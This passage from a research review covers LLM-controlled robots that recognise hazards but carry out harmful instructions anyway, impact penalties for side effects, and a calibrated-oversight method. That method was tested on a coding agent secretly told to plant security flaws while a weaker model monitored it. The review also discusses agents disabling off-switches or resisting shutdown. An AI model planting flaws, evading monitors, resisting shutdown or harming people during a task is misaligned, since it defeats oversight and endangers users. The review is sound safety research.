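In a separate test, the same models saw the same images and instructions, and had only to answer whether carrying out the instruction would pose a safety risk. Ten of the twelve judged more than 87% of the hazardous instructions risky. When they controlled the robot, only two, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon, refused in more than 70% of attempts. Three of the models show how much the gap varies:

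| Model | Instructions judged risky | Safe refusal in control | Harm in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |

GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model of the kind more likely to control a robot in practice, was the best of the three at recognizing risks and by far the worst at acting on them. But Chang and colleagues tested risk recognition only on hazardous instructions, so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100%. Part of the gap between Luna's recognition and its actions could therefore come from a tendency to call instructions risky.

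A smaller experiment on a real robot arm included the missing comparison. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control a low-cost arm in three tasks, such as "put the knife in the toy basket." The model attempted the harmful action in all 15 trials and completed it in four. Grover then showed the model the images from the start of each trial and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. It declined all 15 times, and it accepted all 15 harmless instructions that Grover used as a check. The sample is small and the instructions name the knife and the toy basket, but in these tasks the model could tell dangerous requests from harmless ones.

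The records of these trials suggest why the model didn't use what it knew. In 464 calls while it controlled the arm, the model mentioned grasping in 95% and the harm in only three. Of its 44 cautious sentences, 42 concerned the robot's own motion, such as raising the gripper to avoid dragging the blade. The model thought for about as long before its first movement (a median of 35 reasoning tokens, the small pieces of text a model produces while thinking) as it did when answering the safety question from the words alone (39). This fits Grover's explanation that the control loop prompts the model only for the next motion toward the goal and never to judge whether the goal is acceptable. Grover did not test other versions of the loop, so the explanation remains unproven.

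Part of the problem may have been that Grover's agent had no proper way to refuse, since the control program let it give up only on goals it could not achieve. The agents in LBJ-Bench had an explicit command for refusing, but most seldom used it. Having them write brief reasoning before acting did not help either. In a comparison without the sentence saying the home was real, harm was 41.0% with this reasoning and 39.5% without it.

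Chang and colleagues got better results by adding a reminder that the people, babies and animals in the images were living beings, not dolls or toys. Safe refusals rose from 27.3% to 36.6%, and the share of attempts that caused harm fell from 37.4% to 30.4%. The reminder didn't name any hazard or tell the agent to refuse. It may have corrected the belief that the baby was a doll, prompted the agent to look for victims, or done both.

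The gap might also exist because an agent doesn't know what the objects on the table are. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on RoboHarm, a set of five dangerous tasks, by adding a list of the objects to some agents' prompts. Seven models refused 73% of written requests for step-by-step instructions. When they controlled a simulated robot through its camera images and set the gripper's position, they refused 19% of the time without the list and 18% with it. One task is to put a can on a burner when the can contains compressed air. Given the list and asked only to describe their plan as the robot's controller, the models refused this task in 51 of 70 cases, but they never refused it when they controlled the robot.

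RoboHarm also found the gap on a real robot. Six of the models refused 18% of 612 trials on a two-armed robot, almost exactly the same rate as in simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused every written request but refused none of its trials on the real robot. RoboHarm has only five tasks, each with one wording, so it cannot show how the gap varies across household hazards. In one of those tasks, stabbing a doll, the request itself sounds violent.

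*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, December 2026) reported a similar difference for five Claude models. The models almost always behaved well in written hypotheticals but much less well when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. The smaller model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the six situations to bring out failures, so this rate does not estimate how often it would happen in a home. They found that the models often failed to understand their surroundings. The agents in LBJ-Bench may likewise have failed to see the hazards, or they may have seen them and not acted.

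### What the agents overlook

Chang and colleagues sorted the 1,224 attempts in which VLM agents caused harm by the comments that the agents wrote along the way. Three of their four types come from Sun and colleagues, and attention failure is their own addition:

| Type of failure | What the agent's comments show | Share of harmful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | It mentions neither the victim nor the hazard | 48.7% |
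| Reasoning | It describes one of them accurately but gives no hint of having noticed a danger; one agent wrote, "set it just left of the baby" | 26.2% |
| Alignment | It sees a danger and goes ahead anyway | 16.3% |
| Perception | It gets the victim or the hazard wrong, for example by taking a lit stove to be off | 8.7% |

In about half of the harmful attempts, nothing in the comments indicates that the agent had considered the victim or the hazard. This does not prove that it failed to notice them, because the comments are short and the agent writes them after choosing its actions. The comments are also not enough to distinguish inattention from misperception, because an agent that mistakes the baby for a cushion and says nothing about it counts as an attention failure. This may be why Sun and colleagues, who have no category for attention failures, found misperception to be the most common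 failure on their real robot, whereas it is the rarest in LBJ-Bench.

How often agents failed to mention the hazard varied widely with what was at risk. They left it out in 70.0% of harmful attempts when no living being was in danger, and in 82.2% in scenes of property damage, such as a hot pan and a laptop. The rate was between 15% and 17% when the victim was a baby or a kitten. Agents mentioned other living victims less reliably, leaving out a hand in 43.7% of the harmful attempts where it was the victim and a puppy in 40.4%. Some instructions also name the baby or the animal, which makes a mention more likely. The low rates for babies and kittens therefore may not show that agents look out for living things without being asked.

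Mentioning the victim didn't make the agents much safer. They caused harm in 38.7% of all attempts with a baby as the victim and 38.5% of those with no living victim. In the harmful attempts with a baby, the agents usually either mentioned the baby without working out what their action could do to it, or saw a danger and went ahead.

The poisoning scenes show this most clearly. They ask the robot to put a closed medicine bottle or a cleaning product next to food or within reach of a baby or kitten. Agents refused only 6.7% of these attempts and caused harm in 61.1%. Claude Fable 5.2 caused no harm in the scenes with hot objects, collisions or electricity, but it caused harm in 74.7% of the poisoning attempts, which account for 56 of its 71 harmful attempts. In one, it put medicine next to a baby while "staying clear of the baby." It was avoiding a collision, but the danger was that the baby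 would take the medicine. Like Dennett's first robot, it had the relevant facts but missed what followed from them.

Judging harm by position also matters most in the poisoning scenes. The score treats putting a closed bottle near a baby as harm, just like shutting a door on a kitten, although the first creates a risk and the second probably causes an injury. Some of the harm attributed to the best models is therefore less serious than a reader would assume from the overall percentages.

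### Better training can increase harm

The VLAs in LBJ-Bench seem safer than the VLM agents only because they can seldom do the tasks. As released, they failed in at least 79% of the hazardous attempts. Only one of them, OpenVLA, ever stayed still, in 4.4% of attempts, and it completed none of the safe scenes. Chang and colleagues then trained three of the models further on 540 demonstrations of similar tasks, none of which involved a hazard:

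| Model | Safe scenes completed, before and after | Harm in hazardous scenes, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0% → 16.7% | 1.1% → 11.0% |
| π0 | 0% → 33.3% | 2.0% → 13.8% |
| π0.5 | 19.4% → 38.9% | 19.0% → 34.6% |

The training made the robots better at picking up, placing, pouring and closing. None of these is dangerous in itself, but the robots did them regardless of what was in the way.

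Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HazardArena*, found the same effect using pairs of tasks, one safe and one dangerous, that require almost identical movements. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on either a tray or a stovetop. Four VLAs trained only on the safe tasks also got better at the dangerous ones, and the same pattern appeared on a real robot arm. The researchers also recorded how far each robot progressed toward the harm, so they did not count a robot as cautious if it dropped the power bank just above the stove. Adding demonstrations of refusals to the training helped only to a limited extent. When the safe and dangerous versions looked or sounded alike, the models relied on superficial patterns to decide when to refuse.

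These results make it harder to measure how an input filter affects safety. A filter that removes clutter can make a VLA more successful, and a more successful VLA will probably also carry out dangerous instructions more often, even if the filter hides nothing important. A fair comparison would therefore need to report how many safe tasks the robot completes with and without the filter. If harm rises faster than safe task completion, the filter is probably hiding something the robot needs.

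### Hazards that arise during a task

In LBJ-Bench, the only safe response to a dangerous task is to decline it, but a household robot should usually do the task carefully. The user with the mug, for example, wants the coffee delivered by a route that keeps clear of people. Whether an agent declines obvious dangers may not predict how well it carries a mug along such a route. In LBJ-Bench, 88% of safe refusals came before the arm had moved, so the test provides little evidence about whether agents keep watching for hazards once they have started.

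*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers tasks that a robot can complete safely if it takes precautions. It has 161 simulated household scenarios with 388 risks, some of which appear only after the robot has begun. For example, an agent that has to put an apple on a plate may open the cabinet and find that the plate is dirty. It has to clean the plate before putting the apple on it, and cleaning it afterward doesn't count. GPT-4o completed 81.3% of the tasks, but only 33.8% both successfully and safely. It took 81.5% of the precautions that were due after a risky step, such as turning off the stove, but only 16.7% of those due beforehand. Precautions taken beforehand matter more for side effects that the robot cannot undo, such as a broken vase.

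Lu and colleagues also varied how much help the agents got. Asking them to identify the risks before planning raised the share of precautions they took by an average of 9.3 percentage points, but lowered the share of tasks they completed by 9.4 points. When the prompt listed the exact safety conditions for the task, GPT-4o met 91.2% of them. It could therefore follow most of the precautions but had not thought of them by itself. Users cannot be expected to supply such a list, so the result shows only what agents could do with perfect instructions. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher.

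In another experiment, drawing boxes around the visible objects that the robot could handle raised the share of risks that the models named before planning by an average of 13.5 percentage points. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share rose from 47.8% to 65.7%. The boxes did not show which objects were dangerous. Drawing attention to objects in general can therefore help a model notice hazards, whereas an input filter draws attention to a few objects by removing the others.

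*BeSafe-Bench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of agents, including some that use websites and phones. GPT-5, acting as the planner for a simulated household robot, completed 65.8% of its tasks. It completed 41.0% of all its tasks while breaking a safety condition, so well over half of its successes were unsafe. Of the 13 agents tested, a VLA had the best result, completing 35.19% of its tasks safely. BeSafe-Bench shows that a large share of an agent's successes can be unsafe, which matters because most evaluations of input filters report only success rates. It cannot show whether planners or VLAs are safer, because the two kinds of model were tested on different tasks in different simulators.

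*HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can detect danger when it watches a robot instead of controlling it. The model is shown 438 simulated or AI-generated videos of robots doing something dangerous and must raise an alarm when the danger begins. An alarm earns full marks if it comes between the moment when the robot is visibly heading for trouble and 0.2 seconds before the point of no return. The best model scored 28.42 out of 100. It raised an alarm in 97% of the videos, but in 54% the alarm came before there was anything to warn about.

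Every HomeSafe-Bench video contains a hazard, so a model that raised alarms at random would seem good at detecting danger until someone checked the timing of its alarms. This is another reason to be cautious about the high rates of risk recognition in LBJ-Bench, where models only had to answer yes or no about a still image. HomeSafe-Bench mostly tested small open models, along with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since overtaken. It shows that spotting a hazard in time is a separate skill from knowing that it is dangerous, but it provides no evidence about whether a model would stop a robot arm it was controlling.

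### From unprompted inattention to a relevance mask

None of these agents used an explicit relevance mask. They received the whole camera image, so the tests measure what agents overlook without a filter, not the effect of adding one.

The results do indicate which models an input filter would harm most. In the hidden scenes, an agent can refuse for the right reason only if it finds the danger in the image. Claude Fable 5.2 refused for the right reason in 56.9% of hidden attempts. Many of these refusals might disappear with an input filter, because a filter that painted out the cat would also remove the reason not to close the microwave. GPT-6 Luna refused in none of the hidden attempts, so a filter could not lower its rate. If this reasoning is right, input filters will do more damage as models become more careful, and a test on a careless model could make a filter look harmless. Researchers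 could check this by running both models in the hidden scenes with and without a filter.

The gap between judging a risk and acting on it matters for reward filters such as Masked IRL, which makes its mask by prompting a language model for what the robot needs to pay attention to for the instruction. The model surely has the information that hot coffee can scald a face, but the robot tests suggest that models often fail to use such information unless someone asks about danger. A model that recognizes the risk in conversation may therefore still leave the person out of the mask.

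One advantage of a mask prompt over a control loop is that it makes the model consider each part of the state in turn, so the model cannot skip the person, as agents seem to do in about half of the harmful attempts in LBJ-Bench. But if the prompt asks only whether the person matters to the task, the right answer for the person is still zero when the instruction is "Stay away from the laptop." Grover's results support also asking whether the robot could hurt or damage the item, although nobody has tested this on masks.

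The main risk of the second question is that the model answers yes too often. Almost anything on a table can break or fall, and a mask that keeps everything does not reduce the number of demonstrations needed. Designers would need to test the question on both harmless and dangerous scenes, as Grover did, and count how many unnecessary items it adds.

In 42.5% of the harmful attempts in LBJ-Bench, the agent either correctly mentioned the victim or hazard but did not recognize a danger, or recognized a danger and went ahead anyway. Similarly, a mask that keeps the person solves only part of the problem, because the robot also needs a reward that gives it a reason to stay away from them.

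## Simulation studies of penalties on changing the world

An impact penalty gives a robot a single penalty for changing the world in any way, so the designer doesn't have to list each harm it should avoid. The hope is that the penalty will also prevent harms the designer never thought of. Researchers developed the main versions between 2018 and 2020 and tested them in small simulated worlds.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the robot's reward at each step as

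task reward − *β* × *d*(*s*; *s*′),

where *s* is the actual state, *s*′ is the baseline, *d* measures how far the two are apart, and *β* is the weight of the penalty. The designer has to choose the baseline, the measure and the weight, and each choice can go wrong.

### A vase on the short route

Suppose a robot on a grid earns 10 points for reaching a goal behind a door and loses one point per step. The straight route takes four steps and goes through a square with a vase, while the route around the vase takes six. The designer counts a broken vase as a deviation of 1 and an open door as 0.5, and penalizes both once, at the end.

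| Plan | Task reward | Deviation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight, breaking the vase | 6 | 1.5 | 6 − 1.5*β* |
| Go around | 4 | 0.5 | 4 − 0.5*β* |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot takes the detour, as the designer wants, when *β* is between 2 and 8. Below 2, the straight route is better than the detour. Above 8, the robot stays put, because the penalty for opening the door alone is more than the goal is worth. The range from 2 to 8 depends on the room. If the detour took eight steps, no weight would make it the best plan. The robot would break the vase at weights below 4 and stay put at weights above 4.

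A weighted penalty is more flexible than a ban. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A ban on irreversible changes would forbid this, whereas a penalty allows it if the reward for cooking is high enough.

In this toy version, however, the designer still lists the vase by giving it a number. A useful measure has to produce that number without the designer specifying anything about vases.

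### How to measure a change

One simple penalty measures how hard it would be to return to the baseline. It reaches its maximum as soon as the robot does anything irreversible, so the robot gets the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrate this problem with a level from AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test worlds that Jan Leike and others published in 2017. A box blocks the way to the goal. The robot can push it down into a corner, where it stays forever, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right, where it remains movable. Neither choice lets the robot restore the exact starting state, because it ends up on the other side of the box. The penalty is therefore the same for both, and the robot takes the shorter route.

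Their alternative, relative reachability, looks at every state the robot could have reached from the baseline and measures how many of them it has lost:

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = average over all states *x* of max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0).

Here *R*(*s*; *x*) is the reachability of *x* from *s*. In a world without chance events, it equals *γ* to the power of the number of steps needed, where *γ* is slightly below 1, or zero if the robot can never get there. If *γ* is exactly 1, only permanent losses count. Pushing a box into the corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, so it gets a larger penalty than pushing the box to the right.

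A weakness of the plain average is that it can penalize each successive loss less than the one before. Suppose a room contains ten vases, each either whole or broken, and only permanent losses count. Breaking one vase puts half of all possible states out of reach, breaking a second raises that to three quarters, and breaking a third raises it to seven eighths. The penalty is 0.5 for the first vase and less than 0.001 for the tenth, so a robot that has already broken nine has almost no reason to spare the last. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. That would help, but someone would have to say which states matter.

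Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, uses goals instead of states. The designer gives the robot a set of auxiliary reward functions, which it never has to pursue. Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the total reward the robot could collect on auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* now and then did its best on that goal alone. The penalty for an action is

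*λ* × Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, nothing)| ÷ Σᵢ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, nothing),

which is the change in what the robot could achieve, compared with doing nothing, as a share of everything it could achieve. The weight is *λ* here. Turner and colleagues did not choose the auxiliary goals for their content. Each one gave every state a random number between 0 and 1. This sounds useless, but a broken vase rules out all the states with a whole vase, and some random goals will happen to give those states high scores. In their tests, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effects.

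The penalty counts gains as well as losses in what the robot can achieve. Turner and colleagues chose this because a penalty on losses alone would let a robot that predicts its operators will switch it off prevent the shutdown without penalty, since staying on only increases what it can achieve.

The future-task approach turns the penalty into a bonus. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, argue that side effects matter because people may want the robot to do something else in the same room later. A robot that breaks the vase cannot put flowers in it tomorrow. They treat every possible state as a possible future goal and pay the robot

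*β* × average over goals *i* of *γ* to the power *n*ᵢ,

where *n*ᵢ is the number of steps from the present state to goal *i*. The robot gets the full bonus when its task ends and a small fraction of it at each step before that.

In this simple form, the bonus also rewards the robot for taking a person's food away, because a future task involving the food becomes impossible once the person has eaten it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the robot with an imaginary one that has followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, for the same length of time. If the imaginary robot needs *n*ᵢ′ steps to reach the goal, the exponent becomes the larger of *n*ᵢ and *n*ᵢ′. The robot then gains nothing by keeping a goal reachable when it would otherwise have become unreachable. They prove that in a world without chance events this removes any incentive to interfere for the sake of the bonus,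 because for every goal and at every moment, the robot's bonus is at most *γ* to the power *n*ᵢ′, which is what it would get by following the default.

Chance makes this comparison harder. Suppose a person walks into the room and knocks over a vase one time in ten. The robot should leave the person alone in that one case and avoid breaking the vase itself in the other nine. To tell the cases apart, the robot would have to know what the person was going to do, and Krakovna and colleagues do not see how to implement this outside a simulator.

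### What to compare the world with

The choice of baseline also causes failures. The simplest baseline, the state of the world when the robot started, works as long as nothing else in the room moves. In Krakovna and colleagues' sushi level, a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry customer. A robot with a relative reachability penalty takes the dish off the belt, because the customer eating it would count as a departure from the starting state.

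The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing since the start. With this baseline, the customer gets the sushi. In another level, a vase rides toward the end of the belt, where it will fall and break, and the robot earns its reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so the intact vase counts as a deviation, and the robot is penalized for as long as it stays intact. The robot therefore collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, which researchers call offsetting.

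Turner and colleagues' stepwise inaction baseline compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment. The robot is penalized once for lifting the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. But this baseline can miss delayed harm. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and from then on it will break even if the robot does nothing. To catch such harm, the robot has to simulate what would happen if it took each action and then did nothing.

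Even with this simulation, the stepwise baseline gets one simple case wrong. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper describes a robot that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over and break a vase inside. The simulation predicts this damage, so the robot is penalized for it when it opens the door. The penalty is the same whether or not the robot then closes the door, so it has no reason to close it. The inaction baseline does give the robot a reason to close the door, which is a kind of offsetting that people want.

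Turner and colleagues compared the baselines in 2019 on five small levels, each with one tempting mistake. The mistakes are pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person who paces back and forth, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on its belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person. The table shows whether the robot avoided each one:

| Penalty and baseline | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
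|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility, inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The researchers expect that relative reachability would also pass all five levels if it used a stepwise baseline and penalized gains. The result is therefore stronger evidence about baselines than about which measure is better. Also, none of the levels is like the open door, where the stepwise baseline would probably fail.

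The level with the person is closest to the problem of unmentioned harm, since the reward concerns only the goal square and the robot still goes around the person. But in this game the person disappears on contact, which is a large and permanent change. If a collision had hurt the person but left every square unchanged, the penalty would have been zero.

### Results in the gridworlds

All these levels are tiny, and the researchers present them as demonstrations. The studies also differ in how much their methods favored the penalty. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights for every penalty on every level and kept the one with the best score on a hidden measure, which included whether the robot had behaved safely. Someone designing a home robot has no such measure, because building one would require already knowing which side effects to avoid. The results therefore show that a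 good weight exists on these levels, but not that a designer could find it without the hidden measure.

For the future-task approach, they instead chose the highest weight that still let the robot finish its task, which can be done without knowing the side effects. They tested the approach on the vase and box levels and on two puzzles where the robot collects coins and can ruin boxes by pushing them against walls. Without a bonus, the robot caused one side effect per run in the vase level, one in the box level, two in the two-box puzzle and three in the three-box puzzle. A bonus for being able to return to the starting state helped only in the vase level, because the tasks in the other levels required an irreversible action. The exact future-task bonus prevented every side effect in the first three levels.

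The exact method ran out of memory on the puzzle with three boxes and three coins. An approximation with a small neural network could handle the puzzle, but it caused about one side effect per run, and 0.12 per run even on the simple vase level. Relative reachability is also hard to scale up, because it needs the number of steps between every pair of states, and a real kitchen has far too many states to count.

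### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a harder test, placing the agent in a version of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of living and dead cells. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two living neighbors or more than three. A small disturbance can therefore spread far. The agent earns points for building patterns on blue squares or removing red cells. Green patterns earn it nothing, and many of them fall apart when the agent walks through, so they correspond to the unmentioned vase.

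To score side effects, the researchers run the world once with the agent and once without it, and record 1,000 states after the end of each run. They then calculate how many green cells would have to be moved, and how far, to turn one record into the other. An agent that causes no side effects scores zero. The researchers insist that designers use this score only for testing. They consider it cheating to penalize damage to green cells during training, because side effects are difficult to deal with when there are too many to name.

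Wainwright and Eckersley's own agents were competent at their tasks but careless about side effects. Side effects fell by 30% to 50% early in training, as the agents stopped wandering about, and then leveled off. Wainwright and Eckersley also tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value. On levels where nothing moved by itself, a moderate weight gave the best compromise, though safety remained poor, and higher weights made the agents stop doing their tasks. On levels with spawners, which keep producing new cells at random, the penalty grew whatever the agent did. In an otherwise empty area, such an agent would destroy the spawners to keep them from changing the scene.

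Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, brought attainable utility preservation to four SafeLife tasks. SafeLife has billions of states, too many to give each a random number. The agent instead explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress each view of the grid into a single number. That number served as the only auxiliary goal. The agent then spent a million steps learning how well it could do on this goal and 3.9 million learning the real task with the penalty. The researchers compared it with an agent trained by the same method without a penalty:

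| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% |

These are the best results among the studies discussed here for an impact penalty in a world of this size, and they suggest that a careful agent can still be useful. Agents trained with the simple penalty on changed cells did at least as well on side effects in most of the static tasks, but they always earned less reward, and usually none in tasks with spawners.

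Even with the penalty, three quarters of the damage remained in the task with red cells. Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same eight levels used for training. In a further experiment with a new level for every run, side effects rose but stayed below those of the agent without a penalty.

Nobody can fully explain why the method works. A penalty with more auxiliary goals should detect more kinds of damage, yet agents with four or eight goals did worse than agents with one. Turner and colleagues suspect that one goal is enough because wrecking a pattern makes almost any goal harder for the agent to achieve, but this doesn't explain why adding goals would hurt. Without knowing why a penalty protects green cells, a designer has little basis for expecting it to protect other things, such as a vase.

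### Objections to charging for change

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) reviewed these methods in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* and found problems with all three of the designer's choices. Their first concern is that doing nothing is not always safe. If a driver does nothing on a highway, the car will crash, so a comparison with inaction makes the crash the standard of good behavior. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had instead treated the baseline as what happens by default, which may be bad, and held that an outcome the robot didn't cause is not its side effect.

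That answer works for a robot that comes across trouble, but not for one already partway through a task. A robot arm can usually hold still without hurting anyone, but if it holds still while pouring coffee, the cup overflows. The stepwise baseline treats this overflow as the default outcome, so a penalty that counts changes in both directions would apply if the robot prevented it.

The disagreement over offsetting is about what the task is for. Lindner and colleagues propose that a robot should be free to undo things it did on the way to its goal, such as opening the door, but not the consequences of reaching the goal, such as the vase being safe. Krakovna and colleagues kept the inaction baseline and rewarded the robot in every state where the task is complete, so that it would lose the reward if it put the vase back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues object that this reward may be large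 enough to outweigh side effects that come after completion, that many tasks have no moment of completion, and that a robot that keeps receiving reward has a reason to resist being switched off. They suggest using a causal diagram to identify the consequences of the goal. This would require a diagram for the room, and they leave open how to extend the approach to tasks without a goal state.

Another objection to these penalties becomes stronger as robots improve. In a chaotic world, almost any action eventually changes almost everything, and a robot with an excellent model can foresee this. Moving a mug alters the air currents and, eventually, the weather. A penalty that counts all these changes will keep the robot from moving, while a weight low enough to let it move may also let it do real damage. The SafeLife results partly answer this objection, because the agent with the learned auxiliary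 goal did well among random spawners. But that agent compressed the whole scene into one number and predicted very little in detail, so the results don't show what would happen with a far better predictor. Lindner and colleagues recommend comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the robot's actions, instead of comparing single histories, so that changes that leave those probabilities the same would cancel out.

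Their example of a chemical plant shows why penalizing changes by size alone is not enough. A program that runs the plant is penalized for every kilogram of waste. If one reaction releases one kilogram of poison per batch and another releases five kilograms of oxygen, the program is penalized less for choosing the poison. Raising the penalty's weight only strengthens that preference until the plant shuts down. Amodei and colleagues had made the related point in 2016 that nobody needs to avoid a side effect everyone likes.

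*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tests a case where the right thing to do is to break something. The case comes from a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. In one level, a vat with a person trapped inside stands on the shortest path to the goal. An agent with no penalty smashed the vat to save time, and so freed the person in 98.7% of runs. With a side-effect penalty computed from random goals, which didn't account for the person, the agent avoided breaking the vat, as designed, and freed the person in only 0.3% of runs. Adding a term for the trapped person's situation raised the rate to 99.8%, and the agent still spared the vat when it was empty.

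### Where the list went

Impact penalties shorten the list of side effects a designer has to write. Nobody told Turner and colleagues' agents about crates, pacing people or green cells. But the designer still has to specify some of what that list contained through other choices.

Designers now face part of the relevance problem when they choose what the state records. Every penalty in these studies measures changes in the recorded state, and in a gridworld the programmer has recorded only things that matter to the test. Choosing what to record is Fodor's fridgeon problem in practical form. The 19 numbers in the mug scene give the person's position but not whether their arm is burned. A penalty on those numbers would apply if the robot made the person step back, but not if it scalded them and they stayed where they were. More detail isn't always better, because a state that includes every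 dust particle makes every action look disruptive. Lindner and colleagues add that an advanced system might learn its own description of the world, and the designer would then no longer control the level of detail.

The choice of auxiliary goals also matters. With random goals, the penalty is the same for all changes of the same size, whether they involve poison or oxygen. Designers can instead choose goals that reflect what people value. Turner and colleagues imagined a robot that had first learned to handle vases and clean rooms and would later avoid disrupting either. That would probably work better than random goals, but the designer would again be listing things for the robot to protect. Lindner and colleagues regard the choice of such values as an open problem.

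The robot's behavior also depends on the penalty's weight, *λ*. Turner and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a designer could start with a high weight and lower it until the robot does something useful. Starting high is safe in their gridworlds, because a weight above 1 keeps the robot from ever finishing. Reaching the goal ends the run and with it everything the robot could still achieve, so the penalty equals *λ* and outweighs the reward of 1. Lindner and colleagues reply that the range of good weights can be very narrow, so a designer who lowers the weight in fixed steps may jump straight from a robot that does nothing to one that does harm. In the grid with the eight-step detour, no good weight exists.

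Penalties on change still save work, because describing the objects in a room is easier than listing everything that could go wrong with them, and the same description can be reused for every task. But they save less work than they appear to in gridworlds, where the simulator supplies the description.

### Adjusting the weight while the robot acts

A method from May 2026 deals with the weight directly. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of Turner and colleagues' penalty but let the weight change after every action. They also replace the auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be any programs that give an action a score, such as small language models asked about safety. At each step the system picks the action with the highest

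*U*(*s*, *a*) − *λ*ₜ × Σᵢ |*q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₀)|,

where *U* is the main program's own rating of the action, *q*ᵢ is the score from overseer *i*, and *a*₀ is a safe fallback such as doing nothing. Someone then reports the loss ℓₜ, which is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, and the weight becomes

*λ*ₜ₊₁ = *λ*ₜ + *η*(ℓₜ − *α*).

The designer sets the step size *η* and the target *α*, the share of harmful actions to allow. With *η* at 0.3 and *α* at 5%, each harmful action raises the weight by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel the effect of one harmful action, which is how the rule keeps the rate of harmful actions near one in 20.

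Overman and Bayati prove that after *t* + 1 actions the average loss is at most

*α* + ((*λ̄* − *λ*₀)/*η* + 1) ÷ (*t* + 1),

where *λ*₀ is the starting weight and *λ̄* is a weight so high that the system always chooses the fallback. If *λ̄* is 3 and the weight starts at zero, the extra term is 11 ÷ (*t* + 1). The guaranteed limit is then 16% after 100 actions and 6% after 1,100. The proof needs no assumptions about which situations come up, even if an adversary picks them. It does assume that the fallback never does harm, that the overseers' scores distinguish every other action from it, and that the system learns of each loss. Noisy or delayed reports weaken the guarantee only moderately.

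In the main test, a coding agent had secret instructions to plant a security flaw in about half of 300 software repairs, and a weaker model reviewed each repair in ten calls. Without the penalty, the system accepted a flawed repair in 55.0% of cases. With a target of 5%, it did so in 5.0% of cases, but the share of problems it solved fell from 29.0% to 14.3%, not far above the 12.0% it would have solved by always taking the fallback.

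They also compared the adjustable weight with a fixed one in a gridworld where an agent crosses land with many animals in summer and few in winter. The rates of harm were nearly equal, at about 22.5% of steps with the adjustable weight and 22.9% with the fixed one, but the agent earned a total reward of 70 with the adjustable weight and 62 with the fixed one. The rate of harm also varied much less from run to run with the adjustable weight. In a winter example, the agent with the fixed weight waited up to 33 steps in a row, although there were few animals to harm.

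The loss report is the weak point for harms that nobody mentions, because the system becomes more careful only after somebody has recognized a harm. Somebody must still list what counts as a loss, but this list is easier to write, since most people can tell that a vase is broken without having foreseen it. A guarantee about averages also doesn't suit serious injuries. A target of 5% is tolerable for shifted napkins but far too high for scalded faces, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to rare catastrophes.

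### Adding a penalty to a masked robot

None of these experiments used a physical robot or combined an impact penalty with a relevance mask. The two would be simple to combine for a reward filter, as long as the designer computed the penalty from the full state and not the masked one. The mask would then keep the robot from learning false preferences, and the penalty would discourage it from moving the laptop or knocking over a vase if the state included those objects.

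The penalty's weight would need to be retuned, because a mask changes the rewards. In the grid with the six-step detour, a penalty works because the straight route is worth only two points more than the detour. If a reward for distance from the laptop makes a dangerous route worth ten points more, the same weight may be too small.

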